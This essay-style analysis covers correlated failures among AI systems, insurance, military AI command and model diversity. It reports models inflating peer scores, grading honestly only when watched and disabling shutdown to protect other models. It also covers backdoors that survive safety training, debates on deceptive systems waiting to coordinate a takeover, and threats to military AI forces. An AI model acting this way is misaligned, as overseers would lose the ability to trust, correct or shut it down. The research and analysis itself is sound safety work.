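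If three systems each got 10% of people wrong and their errors were independent, all three would be right for about 73% of people and wrong for about 0.1%. One or two systems would be wrong for the other 27%, so most people whom one system failed could find another that worked. Toups and colleagues found that in every market they studied, the systems succeeded together and failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, and some people got a wrong result from all of them.

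When a provider made its system more accurate, most of the benefit went to people whom the other systems already classified correctly, so people whom every system misclassified gained less than one might expect. If a speech recogniser improves only on voices that its rivals already transcribe correctly, the number of people whom no product transcribes correctly stays the same.

These systems could have failed together because some cases are hard, which is how Eckhardt and Lee explained joint failures of separately written programs. The most useful evidence on this comes from 656 images of skin conditions assessed by three AI models and two dermatologists. The models were right or wrong together more often than the baseline on darker skin, and slightly less often on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference, so images of darker skin were probably not just harder for everyone.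 A gap in the models' training data is a natural explanation, but Toups said the team knew nothing about the training data of the commercial systems. The team also didn't know where companies used those systems, so it couldn't say what harm the errors had done.

Errors in classifying speech or skin are faults in ability, but suppliers that share a fault in values can likewise all fail the same people, leaving them without an alternative. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the suppliers may not know this is happening, since each sees only its own failures.

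### Insuring against one flaw in many companies

An insurer can more easily see such a pattern because it receives claims from many companies. In November 2026 the Swiss insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, a report on how apparently independent AI systems can share weaknesses. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that these shared weaknesses could let failures spread across entire industries.

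*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a report that distinguishes two dangers, concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision logic, even if they have no supplier in common. A company can detect concentration by asking its suppliers what they use, but correlation may become visible only later, through complaints, lawsuits or claims at organisations with no apparent connection.

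This is informed opinion from interviews with 50 experts, 36 of them Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the researchers did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The report's example of a shared dependency is the CrowdStrike failure, which had nothing to do with AI.

Insurers have reason to worry about shared flaws. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. If they all come from one shared flaw, it will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe $1 billion. An insurer that based its premiums only on the average would charge the same in both cases and could go bankrupt in the second.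 *AI risks could push insurers to their limits* (2026), an article on the Swiss financial site finews, reports that such risks are becoming harder to price.

The Zurich report sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The first zone is for limited, well-understood losses, which existing insurance policies can in principle cover. The second is for risks with a known cause that can hit many companies at once, and the third is for errors that are hard to understand or to blame on anyone. The fourth is for systemic risks whose scale and causes nobody can determine in advance. The GPT-4o update would probably have moved between zones, because the cause of its flaw was obscure on the Friday and fairly clear a week later.

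Insurers don't yet seem to have a settled way of handling many AI claims from one cause. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, and generally weren't adding exclusions. Clearer wording helps customers see whether their policy covers a claim, but it doesn't limit how many of them can claim for the same flaw. Lower coverage limits would reduce the insurer's total loss. The Zurich report lists lower limits, higher premiums and new exclusions as possible early signs that a risk is becoming uninsurable. It suggests that governments and insurers may have to share the cost of the largest losses, as they do in some countries for terrorism and natural disasters.

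## Where the comparison with crops and software fails for AI values

Crops have failed together, and so have computers, but AI systems with shared values might not fail in the same way. Hedden and Raghavan urge caution about the farming analogy in particular. The most important differences are what sets off the failure, whether people notice it, how quickly they can repair it, and whether the failing things can act on purpose. Whether each difference makes the AI case milder or worse depends partly on what the systems are doing. An automated army is a useful test case because mistakes there are serious and an opponent is looking for weaknesses.

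### An army that runs on one model

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Stefan Torges, Forethought, October 2026) describes a military force in which nobody can refuse an order. In a human army, orders pass down through many people who have some room to question or delay them, or to refuse plainly illegal ones. Militaries have begun to replace some of these people. In the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones that do the work of human wingmen. The next step is a lead drone that turns a general order, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, into instructions for a swarm. If this continues up the chain of command, one person could direct an entire force of this kind.

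Torges worries that outsiders could hack the force, insiders could use it to stage a coup, or AI systems could pursue their own aims. He thinks the catastrophic version is years away, but AI already does some military work. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 38-day Operation Epic Fury. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that AI advice can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control.

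Concentrated command is a different danger from monoculture, because one commander could control ten unrelated models and ten commanders could all use the same model. They can also combine. Torges points out that if every drone runs the same AI system, someone who inserts a backdoor (a hidden way to control it) could compromise the whole force without capturing a command post.

### What sets off the failure

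A crop disease has to spread from field to field, which took the 1970 maize blight several months. A flaw in the values that AI systems share may cause harm in many of them as soon as they face a new situation. Suppose every drone in a force has learned to put speed ahead of checking whether a target is a civilian. This does no harm in exercises on an empty range, but on the first day of fighting in a city, thousands of drones could make the same mistake without any contact between them. The CrowdStrike failure is a closer parallel than any blight. Quarantine and distance can't help, because every drone already has the flaw.

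Safety training may not remove a flaw that appears only under certain conditions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues with a model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Several standard methods combined, including training against adversarial prompts, could fail to remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted it themselves, so the experiment is evidence that such a flaw can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces one.

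The AI case is milder in one respect, because new situations don't evolve to defeat a repair. Crop diseases can, as banana growers learned after switching to Cavendish. If developers train the drones to check their targets properly in cities, cities won't evolve in response.

An enemy that captures a drone can try thousands of inputs on it, then save the most damaging one for an important battle. The attack can adapt as a disease does, but it doesn't have to spread from drone to drone. Because the enemy can trigger the same failure in many drones at once, the military case is worse than the farming one. The difference is smaller for chatbots, because users rarely all meet the same odd situation at once.

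### Whether anyone notices

People can disagree about whether an AI system's values are flawed, whereas the disease in farmers' maize was visible and undisputed. Forethought's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* describes a general who orders an autonomous corps to secure the Capitol. He shows the AI a memo stating that the deployment is lawful, written by the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The AI thinks the legal reasoning is bad, but it doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. If it obeys, it may be helping a coup, but if it refuses, it puts its own legal judgement above that of a legitimate human authority.

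The paper deliberately offers no solution. If every system in the corps would obey the general, some people would call this a shared flaw and others would say the systems were working as intended. When GPT-4o flattered its users, OpenAI could point to its own rule against sycophancy. In the general's case, people disagree about what the rule should be, so they can't determine by testing the AI whether it has a flaw. This makes a shared flaw harder to detect than it was in maize.

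When people do agree on a standard, AI systems are easier to examine than crops. A developer can test a model in many simulated situations before release and search records of its behavior after release. Somebody still has to think of the right situations to test. There are also too many records for people to read, so developers use AI to judge them.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges can systematically prefer answers from models in their own family or from student models that learned from them. Kim and colleagues found that judges were especially likely to overrate weaker models from their own developer or family. They recommend measuring each judge's errors on each model against known correct answers, which works for exam questions but not for a case like the general's order, where there is no answer key.

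Using a model from another lineage as a judge may help less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Their mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause. The trend was stronger in models trained further to follow instructions, and using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. These results concern answers to questions, and models could still differ more in their values than in their answers.

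A judge might also mislead people deliberately. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests in which models inflated the scores of underperforming models to save them from being shut down. In some cases, a model pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were monitoring it and changed the scores when it thought they weren't. More knowledgeable judges would not fix this, since the judges already knew the right scores.

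### How quickly people can repair it

OpenAI replaced its flattering model in about a day, whereas replacing Texas cytoplasm took about two years. This speed is the clearest way the AI case is milder, but it depends on people still controlling the systems and having a suitable replacement.

In a war, people may be unable to reach the systems to repair them. Jamming is now common on battlefields, and autonomous drones are attractive partly because they can work without communications. Torges suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear forces, which have different defaults for different actions when communications fail. For example, bombers that took off on a warning returned to base unless they received authenticated orders to strike. If drones likewise stopped any escalation when they lost contact, a flaw could do less damage before someone repaired it.

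The channel that delivers repairs can also cause a mass failure, as CrowdStrike's did. Torges recommends separate update channels for different parts of the force, each with its own staff and cryptographic keys. He also suggests denying the force's commanders access to the model's weights and updates, so that they can't easily remove its safeguards. These measures would slow the repair of a flaw that the whole force shares, because several teams would have to install the fix. The delay is probably worth it for a force that an enemy is trying to take over.

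Finding a suitable replacement may be harder than installing it quickly. Restoring an earlier version doesn't help if the flaw came from the method used to train every version. Dung and Mai therefore recommend keeping alternative training methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, it would help to have a method ready that is less likely to produce this resistance. Seed companies already had replacement lines in 1970, but AI developers might first have to make a new training method work on a leading model, which could take far longer than a growing season.

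### Whether AI systems could wait

Hubinger argued in 2020 that AI systems with shared aims might hide a problem until it is widespread, which plants can't do with a disease. He was concerned about deceptive systems, which behave well while people are checking them so that they can pursue other aims later.

A lone deceptive system might be unable to wait, because another system with different aims could act first or its developers could replace it with one that has different values. It might therefore act while its chances were poor and fail, alerting people to the danger. Hubinger reasoned that if all the deceptive systems have the same aims, they don't face this pressure, because a replacement or any system that acted first would share those aims. They could all wait until they were likely to succeed together, and by then people might be unable to recover.

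Shah replied that people could get a warning in several other ways:

- An early system is too incompetent to have clear aims, but does something bad enough to show what a more capable one would do.
- A system tries to deceive people and they catch it.
- A system that is about to be replaced takes a risk that it knows is unlikely to pay off.
- Researchers convincingly demonstrate that a system is deceptive.
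- Another AI system exposes it.

Shah accepted that uniformity makes exposure by another AI less likely, but thought it had little effect on the rest. He pointed out that people deceive each other all the time without waiting until they can take over the world. An AI system might, for example, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. He thought people would miss all such warnings only if AI systems suddenly went from barely able to deceive anyone to coordinating a successful betrayal.

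Hubinger answered that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle, and that a system has less reason to take desperate risks if its successor will share its aims. He agreed that researchers might discover deception in the laboratory, but he didn't count that as a "warning shot", a term he reserved for obvious harm in the real world.

Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about whether uniform training would produce uniform wrong aims. Shah saw no reason why it should. Hubinger gave several: copies have the same aims, further training mostly preserves them, deceptive systems can influence how people build the next generation, and similar training favours similar simple substitutes for what developers wanted. These are reasons to expect similar aims, but systems need more than similar aims to wait together. Shah noted that even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for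 itself. For example, two copies that each want to control the same computer have conflicting aims, even though they want the same thing. Hubinger thought that copies could usually cooperate anyway.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, took an intermediate view. He treated taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work as separate abilities that could all improve gradually. If systems became good at deception and at judging their chances before they were able to take over, the first attempt would probably succeed. He compared this to a mutiny in which the crew keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain gets no warning even though the crew did not change suddenly.

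Shah agreed that people might never see a failed takeover, but didn't think this mattered much, because smaller incidents could persuade experts to act. He estimated how likely various warnings were, assuming that abilities grew without sudden jumps and that developers had not solved the problem by the time AI systems could cause the harm in question.

| Warning | Shah's example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
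| Some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Comparable to an ordinary crime | An AI system running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI system blows up an enemy's building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

Kokotajlo expected some minor warnings too, but doubted that they would make institutions much more careful.

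Hubinger's conclusion requires AI systems to have stable long-term aims that are similar enough for them to cooperate, to hide those aims throughout testing and use, and to judge their chances well. He said he was quite uncertain about the first condition. Shah's argument requires some systems to be bad at hiding their aims while people still have time to respond, and people to take the evidence seriously. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the order in which systems gain the abilities.

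Later evidence has confirmed that people can get smaller warnings. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the study behind Fortune's story, tested models from several developers and found that all of them acted to protect another model without being given that goal. Some disabled shutdown processes. This is the kind of laboratory demonstration that Shah expected, and the models were not good enough at hiding to prevent it. It also gives some support to Hubinger's idea that AI systems might side with each other. But protecting another model is much less than planning together, and because researchers caught these models, the study is poor evidence about models that could avoid detection.

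Kokotajlo's reading fits this record best. People have had small warnings and may get larger ones, but they shouldn't count on a failed takeover attempt to warn them. Whether the small warnings are enough depends on how people respond, and seed companies mostly ignored Worf's warning about Texas cytoplasm in 1968. AI systems' agency adds little to the ordinary danger of a shared flaw unless they can coordinate and want the same things. In that case, their agency makes the AI case much worse than anything in farming.

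### Whether separate labs would be independent

Torges proposes protecting an army by having it buy models from different vendors, which he calls decorrelation. This should work well against a backdoor in one vendor's model. A mixed force gives intruders more ways in, but he argues that one compromised drone is not a large risk.

Different vendors may still have the same weaknesses if they train their models in the same way. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for giving AI systems sound values:

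- **Human feedback** rewards answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** uses an AI's ratings, based on a written set of principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a capable model on the imperfect guidance of a weaker supervisor.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge and rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering** finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alters them.
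- **Scientist AI** would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined result.

They then asked which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
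| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good values | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model bad in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
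| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The table follows Dung and Mai's summary, but their discussion is less favourable to iterated amplification, which they think is also vulnerable to deception and collusion.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their weaknesses. They are also the cheapest to use, because they fit the way companies already train models. Scientist AI has fewer weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company racing its competitors is unlikely to choose it. Texas cytoplasm spread for a similar reason, because it saved every seed company the same expense.

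Dung and Mai asked whether several techniques would protect one AI system, but their analysis also applies to separate labs. If models tend to fake good values early in training, this could happen at every lab that relies on feedback, even if the labs share no weights, data or staff. An army that bought models from three such labs could see all three fail for the same reason.

The analysis probably overstates how often labs would fail together. It is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. It counts a technique as having a weakness if the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a given condition, so one lab could fail while another with the same weakness does not. The wide spread in Gray Swan's cheating rates also suggests that how a lab trains its models matters a great deal. The table identifies conditions worth worrying about, but it can't provide the correlation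 that a probability model needs.

The comparison can still help with choosing a second alignment technique. Suppose the first fails 10% of the time. If the second also fails 10% of the time, but always under the same conditions, the chance that both fail is still 10%. If the second fails 30% of the time but independently of the first, that chance falls to 3%. Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favour techniques with different weaknesses over more reliable ones with the same weaknesses. They think debate and representation engineering would complement each other well, because each works under most of the conditions in which the other fails. They don't know of anyone who has built debate into a leading general-purpose model yet.

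### Which safeguards commanders would accept

Armies may not adopt the safeguards they most need. Based on the history of nuclear weapons, Torges expects commanders to welcome measures that protect their own control, such as cryptographic proof that an order is genuine. Using a mix of AI models doesn't restrict a commander, but it makes a force harder to integrate, so he expects armies to adopt measures like this in some cases and drop them in others.

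Commanders resist measures that let someone else block their orders. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and every attempt to change this has failed. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, a missile officer, after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Torges is somewhat more hopeful about AI systems that refuse only plainly illegal orders, because contractors could build in such refusals without a new law. They would first have to make the refusals accurate, predictable and hard for an enemy to trigger.

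An army could buy AI models from five vendors to guard against hackers, yet require every model to obey any authenticated order. The models might have different backdoors and blind spots, but a general with a legal memo could still send all of them to the Capitol. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI could make it possible to replace soldiers with systems loyal to a single person.

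## What uniform values offer, and the risks of many lineages

An army that buys AI models from five vendors is harder to subvert than one that relies on a single vendor, but it has five models to coordinate, predict and repair. Uniformity makes each of these jobs easier. Anyone who wants more value lineages has to show that the protection is worth the extra work and that the additional lineages aren't dangerous themselves.

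### Cooperation between similar systems

Hubinger thought that easy cooperation between similar AI systems would reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents from failed coordination and catastrophic conflicts from failed bargaining. Shah replied that the same argument would apply to people, who are also structurally very similar yet often fail to coordinate or bargain. Even identical systems can serve rival owners. If two companies use copies of one model to negotiate a contract with each other, each copy will try to get a better price for its own company.

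Hubinger accepted that AI systems would take on their users' conflicting interests, though he expected them to be much more alike than people. He was more worried about people having to bargain with a powerful system that didn't share their values. Since he expected nearly all systems to be sound or nearly all to be flawed, he thought people with sound AI systems were unlikely to face this. That is reassuring only if the systems are all sound, because flawed systems that are good at cooperating could more easily act together against people.

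Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested a simple kind of cooperation: giving the same answer as someone else without communicating. They asked 301 people in the United States and 16 language models to respond to 12 open-ended requests, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. One group of people only had to give a valid answer, a second could earn a dollar by matching a random partner's answer, and a third could earn a dollar by giving a different answer from their partner's. The models got similar instructions, which mentioned a reward but involved no money. Each model answered each request 50 times under each set of instructions. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

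| Players | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models did respond to the rewards. Copies of a model gave the same answer less than half as often when they were supposed to differ, but they still matched about seven times as often as people did. Pairing different models removed two thirds of these matches.

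Being alike makes it easier for players to match and harder for them to differ. If a model always gives the same answer to a given request, two copies of it will always match, even when they need to differ. Choosing at random works well when players need to differ. For example, two people who each pick a random letter of the alphabet will pick different ones 96% of the time.

The models could generate enough different answers to do better. When the researchers told them to list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Some models were also much better than others. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 gave the same answer 93% of the time when they should have differed, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at differing, so newer models may have narrowed the gap with people.

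These results support Hubinger's view that similar systems can easily settle on the same action. They don't test Shah's objection about rival owners, because both players in each game won or lost together.

Differences are useful when many people want the same scarce thing. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. Agents running GPT, Claude and Gemini all favoured the same company on the first day, and it attracted up to 76% of requests, far more than it could handle. Mixing the three vendors' models had no clear effect on this concentration. Telling the agents how much capacity each company had left reduced it by a third.

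The favourite company may have been a good choice, since a simple scoring rule also sent it a large share of the loads. When different models agree for a good reason, adding another vendor won't make their choices more varied, and giving the models better information may be cheaper and more effective.

### A constitution that rivals can check

People can plan around AI systems more easily if they know what those systems will refuse to do. In *The importance of AI character* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill and Davidson imagine that country A is six months ahead of country B in AI. Without an agreement, B can't tell whether A's AI would obey an order to depose B's leaders, so B assumes it would and threatens to attack A's data centres. If both countries' systems follow a constitution that the two governments have negotiated and can verify, B knows that A's AI will not help depose its leaders.

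MacAskill and Davidson call this approach compromise alignment. It involves working out what a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept, getting their agreement in advance and, ideally, letting them check that companies' AI systems comply. They contrast it with intent alignment, in which an AI follows the intentions of a particular person or group, and moral alignment, in which it follows a particular view of ethics.

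Verification is the hardest part. Country A could show inspectors one model and use another in its army, or retrain the approved model after they leave. Even if both sides are honest, a shared document doesn't guarantee shared behaviour. In Zhang and Sleight's tests, OpenAI's models disagreed on some requests despite having the same value specification. Predictable systems are also easier to exploit. An enemy that knows every drone will hold fire near a hospital may put its missile launchers there.

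The agreement doesn't require AI systems to be alike in every respect. Country B needs to know whether Country A's AI will help overthrow foreign governments, but it has no reason to care how the AI gives career advice. MacAskill and Davidson themselves think the best world probably has AI systems with many different characters.

### One repair and one audit

When a company runs every copy of a model on its own servers, one correction reaches all of them, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Inspection also takes less work when there is only one lineage. Suppose testers have 1,000 working days, and each day they spend on a flawed lineage has a 0.3% chance of revealing the flaw, which its developer then fixes. They have a 95% chance of finding a flaw if there is only one lineage, but if they divide their days equally among ten, their chance of finding any given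 flaw falls to 26%.

If there are 1,000 AI systems in total and each lineage starts with a 10% chance of a flaw, an average of 5 systems would still be flawed after testing with all systems in one lineage, compared with 74 if there were ten lineages.

A single lineage still has the worse worst case, with a 0.5% chance that at least half of all systems have an undetected flaw, compared with about 0.04% for ten independent lineages. The calculation also favors uniformity by assuming that every extra day of testing is as useful as the last. Extra days would not have helped Hooker's team, which had the wrong strain of fungus. Ten separate testing teams might ask a question that one large team never thinks of.

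### Whether a shared system shuts people out

A common moral objection to monoculture is that it excludes the same people everywhere. Kathleen Creel and her co-authors argue that if every employer uses one algorithm, an applicant it ranks badly has nowhere else to go. Hedden and Raghavan reject this argument for hiring, because the number of jobs doesn't depend on the algorithm. Firms with the same ranking can't all hire the same person, so the firm that chooses second hires the runner-up. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 of them will be unemployed whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

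Hedden and Raghavan respond to the objection that a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole ethnic group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against that group than all of 90 different algorithms are. They answer that people can miss out even if no algorithm ranks them last. An applicant whom every firm ranks second will get no job if each firm has a different first choice.

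They illustrate this with three applicants and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given applicant misses out in two of them. If the firms have separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs, and the applicant misses out in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, the chance of missing out is one third either way. Sharing an algorithm is more dangerous for groups if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against one group or another, and safer if none does.

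The simulated job market in which a shared model left most applicants without interviews doesn't contradict this, because Kim and colleagues counted interviews rather than jobs. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is often worth little to someone who isn't hired, though they accept that it can give practice and confidence.

Their reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They point out that film awards are different, because every jury can honour the same actor. Many uses of AI are more like awards than jobs. If every speech recogniser fails on one person's accent, nobody else gets a better transcript as a result. So it is still a concern that every commercial system failed some people in the study by Toups and colleagues.

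### What separate systems learn

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate systems make better use of information. They cite a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which each firm has its own equally accurate algorithm and the algorithms make independent errors. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best applicants get jobs approaches 100%. One imperfect algorithm can't achieve this, however many firms use it. The result holds only if very large errors are rare. If they are common enough, hiring becomes no better than chance as the number of firms grows.

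Hedden and Raghavan reply, as they did to the earlier hiring model, that one system could combine the separate estimates. In principle, such an ensemble can do at least as well as separate systems because it can reproduce their choices, though gathering the estimates may be impractical.

Hedden and Raghavan consider a lack of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options, each time picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may stop choosing it and never discover their mistake. When everyone shares one record, society has only one chance to avoid this. If separate groups keep their own records, luck differs between the groups, and some groups may return to the better option. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more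 likely to leave society wrong about which option is better.

They then simulated firms that hired from a pool of 100 candidates for 200 rounds. Firms with separate information made better hires than firms that all had the same limited information. But an ensemble that began with everything the separate firms knew made the best hires, and society learned roughly as much about the candidates as it did with separate firms.

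Large platforms already experiment with options that look worse, and users add some variety themselves when they ignore a recommendation. These points weaken the objection for search engines and shopping sites. The objection may be stronger for values, because if every AI system gives the same kind of moral advice, nobody will see how another kind would have worked.

Ensembles may also work better for questions of fact than for questions of value. The average of ten opinions about an applicant's ability is usually more accurate than any one of them. It is less clear how to average a model that obeys every authenticated order with one that refuses illegal orders.

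Hedden and Raghavan mainly study hiring, with shorter remarks on lending, college admissions and drug discovery, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. They give good reasons to think that monoculture need not be unfair or inefficient. But none of their models includes a hidden flaw that harms everyone at once, so their arguments don't show that monoculture is safe.

### More projects, more chances of a dangerous one

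One safety argument against having many lineages is that each new AI project adds to the chance that someone builds a dangerous system. If one such system can do irreparable harm, ten projects are riskier than a single project that takes the same care. In the earlier example, there was a 65% chance that at least one of ten lineages had a serious flaw.

The argument assumes that attack is easier than defence. An AI system might help someone engineer a virus that kills people faster than other systems can help develop and distribute a vaccine. In that case, having systems with sound values three months earlier would do little to protect people.

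Competition can also give each project a reason to neglect safety so as not to fall behind. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but it could also prompt China to speed up. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might also find it harder to pause at a crucial moment.

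The effect on theft is uncertain too. A single project would probably be harder to steal from because it would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but thieves would also have more reason to try. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. That conclusion is about the number of organisations, which can differ from the number of lineages because one project could build several very different systems.

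Supporters of having several projects can also point out that one careful developer may help everyone by publishing a better training method, or convincing evidence that the usual methods produce dangerous systems. This requires companies to share valuable secrets or governments to act on the evidence. As long as no AI system can do irreparable harm by itself, adding a careful developer could easily do more good than adding a careless one does damage. But once AI systems can design weapons that threaten everyone, the careless developer could matter much more.

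### Many flawed systems

Extra lineages might also fail to protect people, even if they don't add to the danger. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if a thousand AI systems had slightly different strange goals, none of them would have a reason to keep people alive and free. They accept that variety might help if developers could make one system in ten care about people in the right way, because those systems might strike a deal on humanity's behalf. But they think developers are nowhere near even that.

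A 10% chance of a sound AI system can mean two things. It might mean that about one lineage in ten will turn out well, in which case building 20 lineages would give an 88% chance of at least one sound one. Or it might mean that present methods have a 10% chance of working at all. Then 20 lineages trained with those methods would nearly all be sound or nearly all be flawed, and building more would barely raise the chance of getting a sound one.

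The wide spread in Gray Swan's cheating rates is some evidence that results really vary among developers and models. But it is weak evidence about the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, which would be far more capable than any Gray Swan has tested.

### Whether rivals can restrain one another

The best reply to both arguments is that rival systems, and the companies that build them, can watch each other. Forethought notes that competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct. If a developer gave its models a secret loyalty to its chief executive, a rival's engineers might discover it. If there were only one project, fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover it.

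King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a more ambitious proposal, in which several AI systems, each partly aligned with different human values, would compete, cooperate and counterbalance any system that became harmful. The researchers tested the idea by giving some AI systems the role of putting human welfare first, some the role of favouring the environment and others no particular values. They tried to push the systems toward extreme positions with provocative ethical questions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but this rigidity also made them harder to correct if they were already wrong.

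That experiment used old models playing roles in a conversation. An AI system that can win an argument can't necessarily stop another system that controls money or weapons.

Exposing a dangerous system is easier than restraining it, because one honest and competent observer can expose it if people listen, while restraining it takes enough power to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is therefore stronger against plans that rely on restraint. Flawed systems might well restrain each other to protect their own aims, but those aims give them no reason to protect people. Even exposure isn't certain, since AI models have sometimes protected each other from shutdown in tests.

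### How much moral diversity is best

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 people should share power after AI has become extremely capable, if the aim is to get close to the best possible future. The estimate assumes that any two of these people differ about as much as two randomly chosen living people. It doesn't mean that the world needs 10,000 AI lineages, because one lineage could serve a million people who disagree with each other.

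In one of Forethought's models, a few people, called bodhisattvas, want to use distant galaxies to support as many kinds of flourishing life as possible. Rivals want the same galaxies for something incompatible, and everyone else cares mainly about resources closer to home. The future's value is the bodhisattvas' share, B / (R + B), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If each type makes up one person in 10,000, 1,000 powerholders would achieve about 9% of the possible value on average. The average rises to about 43% with 10,000 powerholders and almost 50% with 100,000, after which adding more makes hardly any difference.

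Another benefit comes from trade. Suppose each person values some shared good a thousandth as much as their favourite private project. No one will contribute to the shared good on their own. But if more than a thousand people agree that they will all contribute, each of them gains more than they give up. Powerholders may also think more carefully about their values if they have equals who disagree with them. Most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100.

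The main danger is that one powerholder will want to destroy everything or be reckless enough to risk it. When Forethought adds such people to the model, extra powerholders help only up to about 10,000. Forethought considers it fairly unlikely that anyone could do so much damage alone. The urn argument is based on the opposite assumption, that one bad actor can ruin things for everyone, which explains much of the difference between their conclusions.

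Forethought warns that its numbers are very sensitive to guesses, such as the share of bodhisattvas, which it puts anywhere between one person in four and one in a million. Its models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the fact that people who seize power together are usually alike. Forethought thinks the best amount of diversity is probably higher than its models suggest.

### Middle courses and their costs

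Staged release keeps a single lineage but limits how many people a new flaw reaches at first. If a flaw shows up in one conversation in 100,000 and the first group of users has a million conversations, the developer can expect about ten cases before the wider release. A flaw that appears only in a war will probably not show up in that first stage, and early users may like a flaw, as those who tried the flattering GPT-4o did. Staging also delays repairs, so developers need a faster route for urgent ones. A faulty urgent repair could then reach everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's file did.

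A reserve line offers protection after a flaw appears, if the replacement doesn't share the flaw. Someone must pay to train, test and maintain a model that earns little, and its faults will go undiscovered if nobody uses it. A company could give the reserve 5% of its ordinary work, which would keep staff familiar with it and reveal some of its problems. This would make the company somewhat less efficient every day but allow a faster switch in an emergency. Even a ready replacement can take time to install, as DoorDash's estimate of six months for one of its models suggests.

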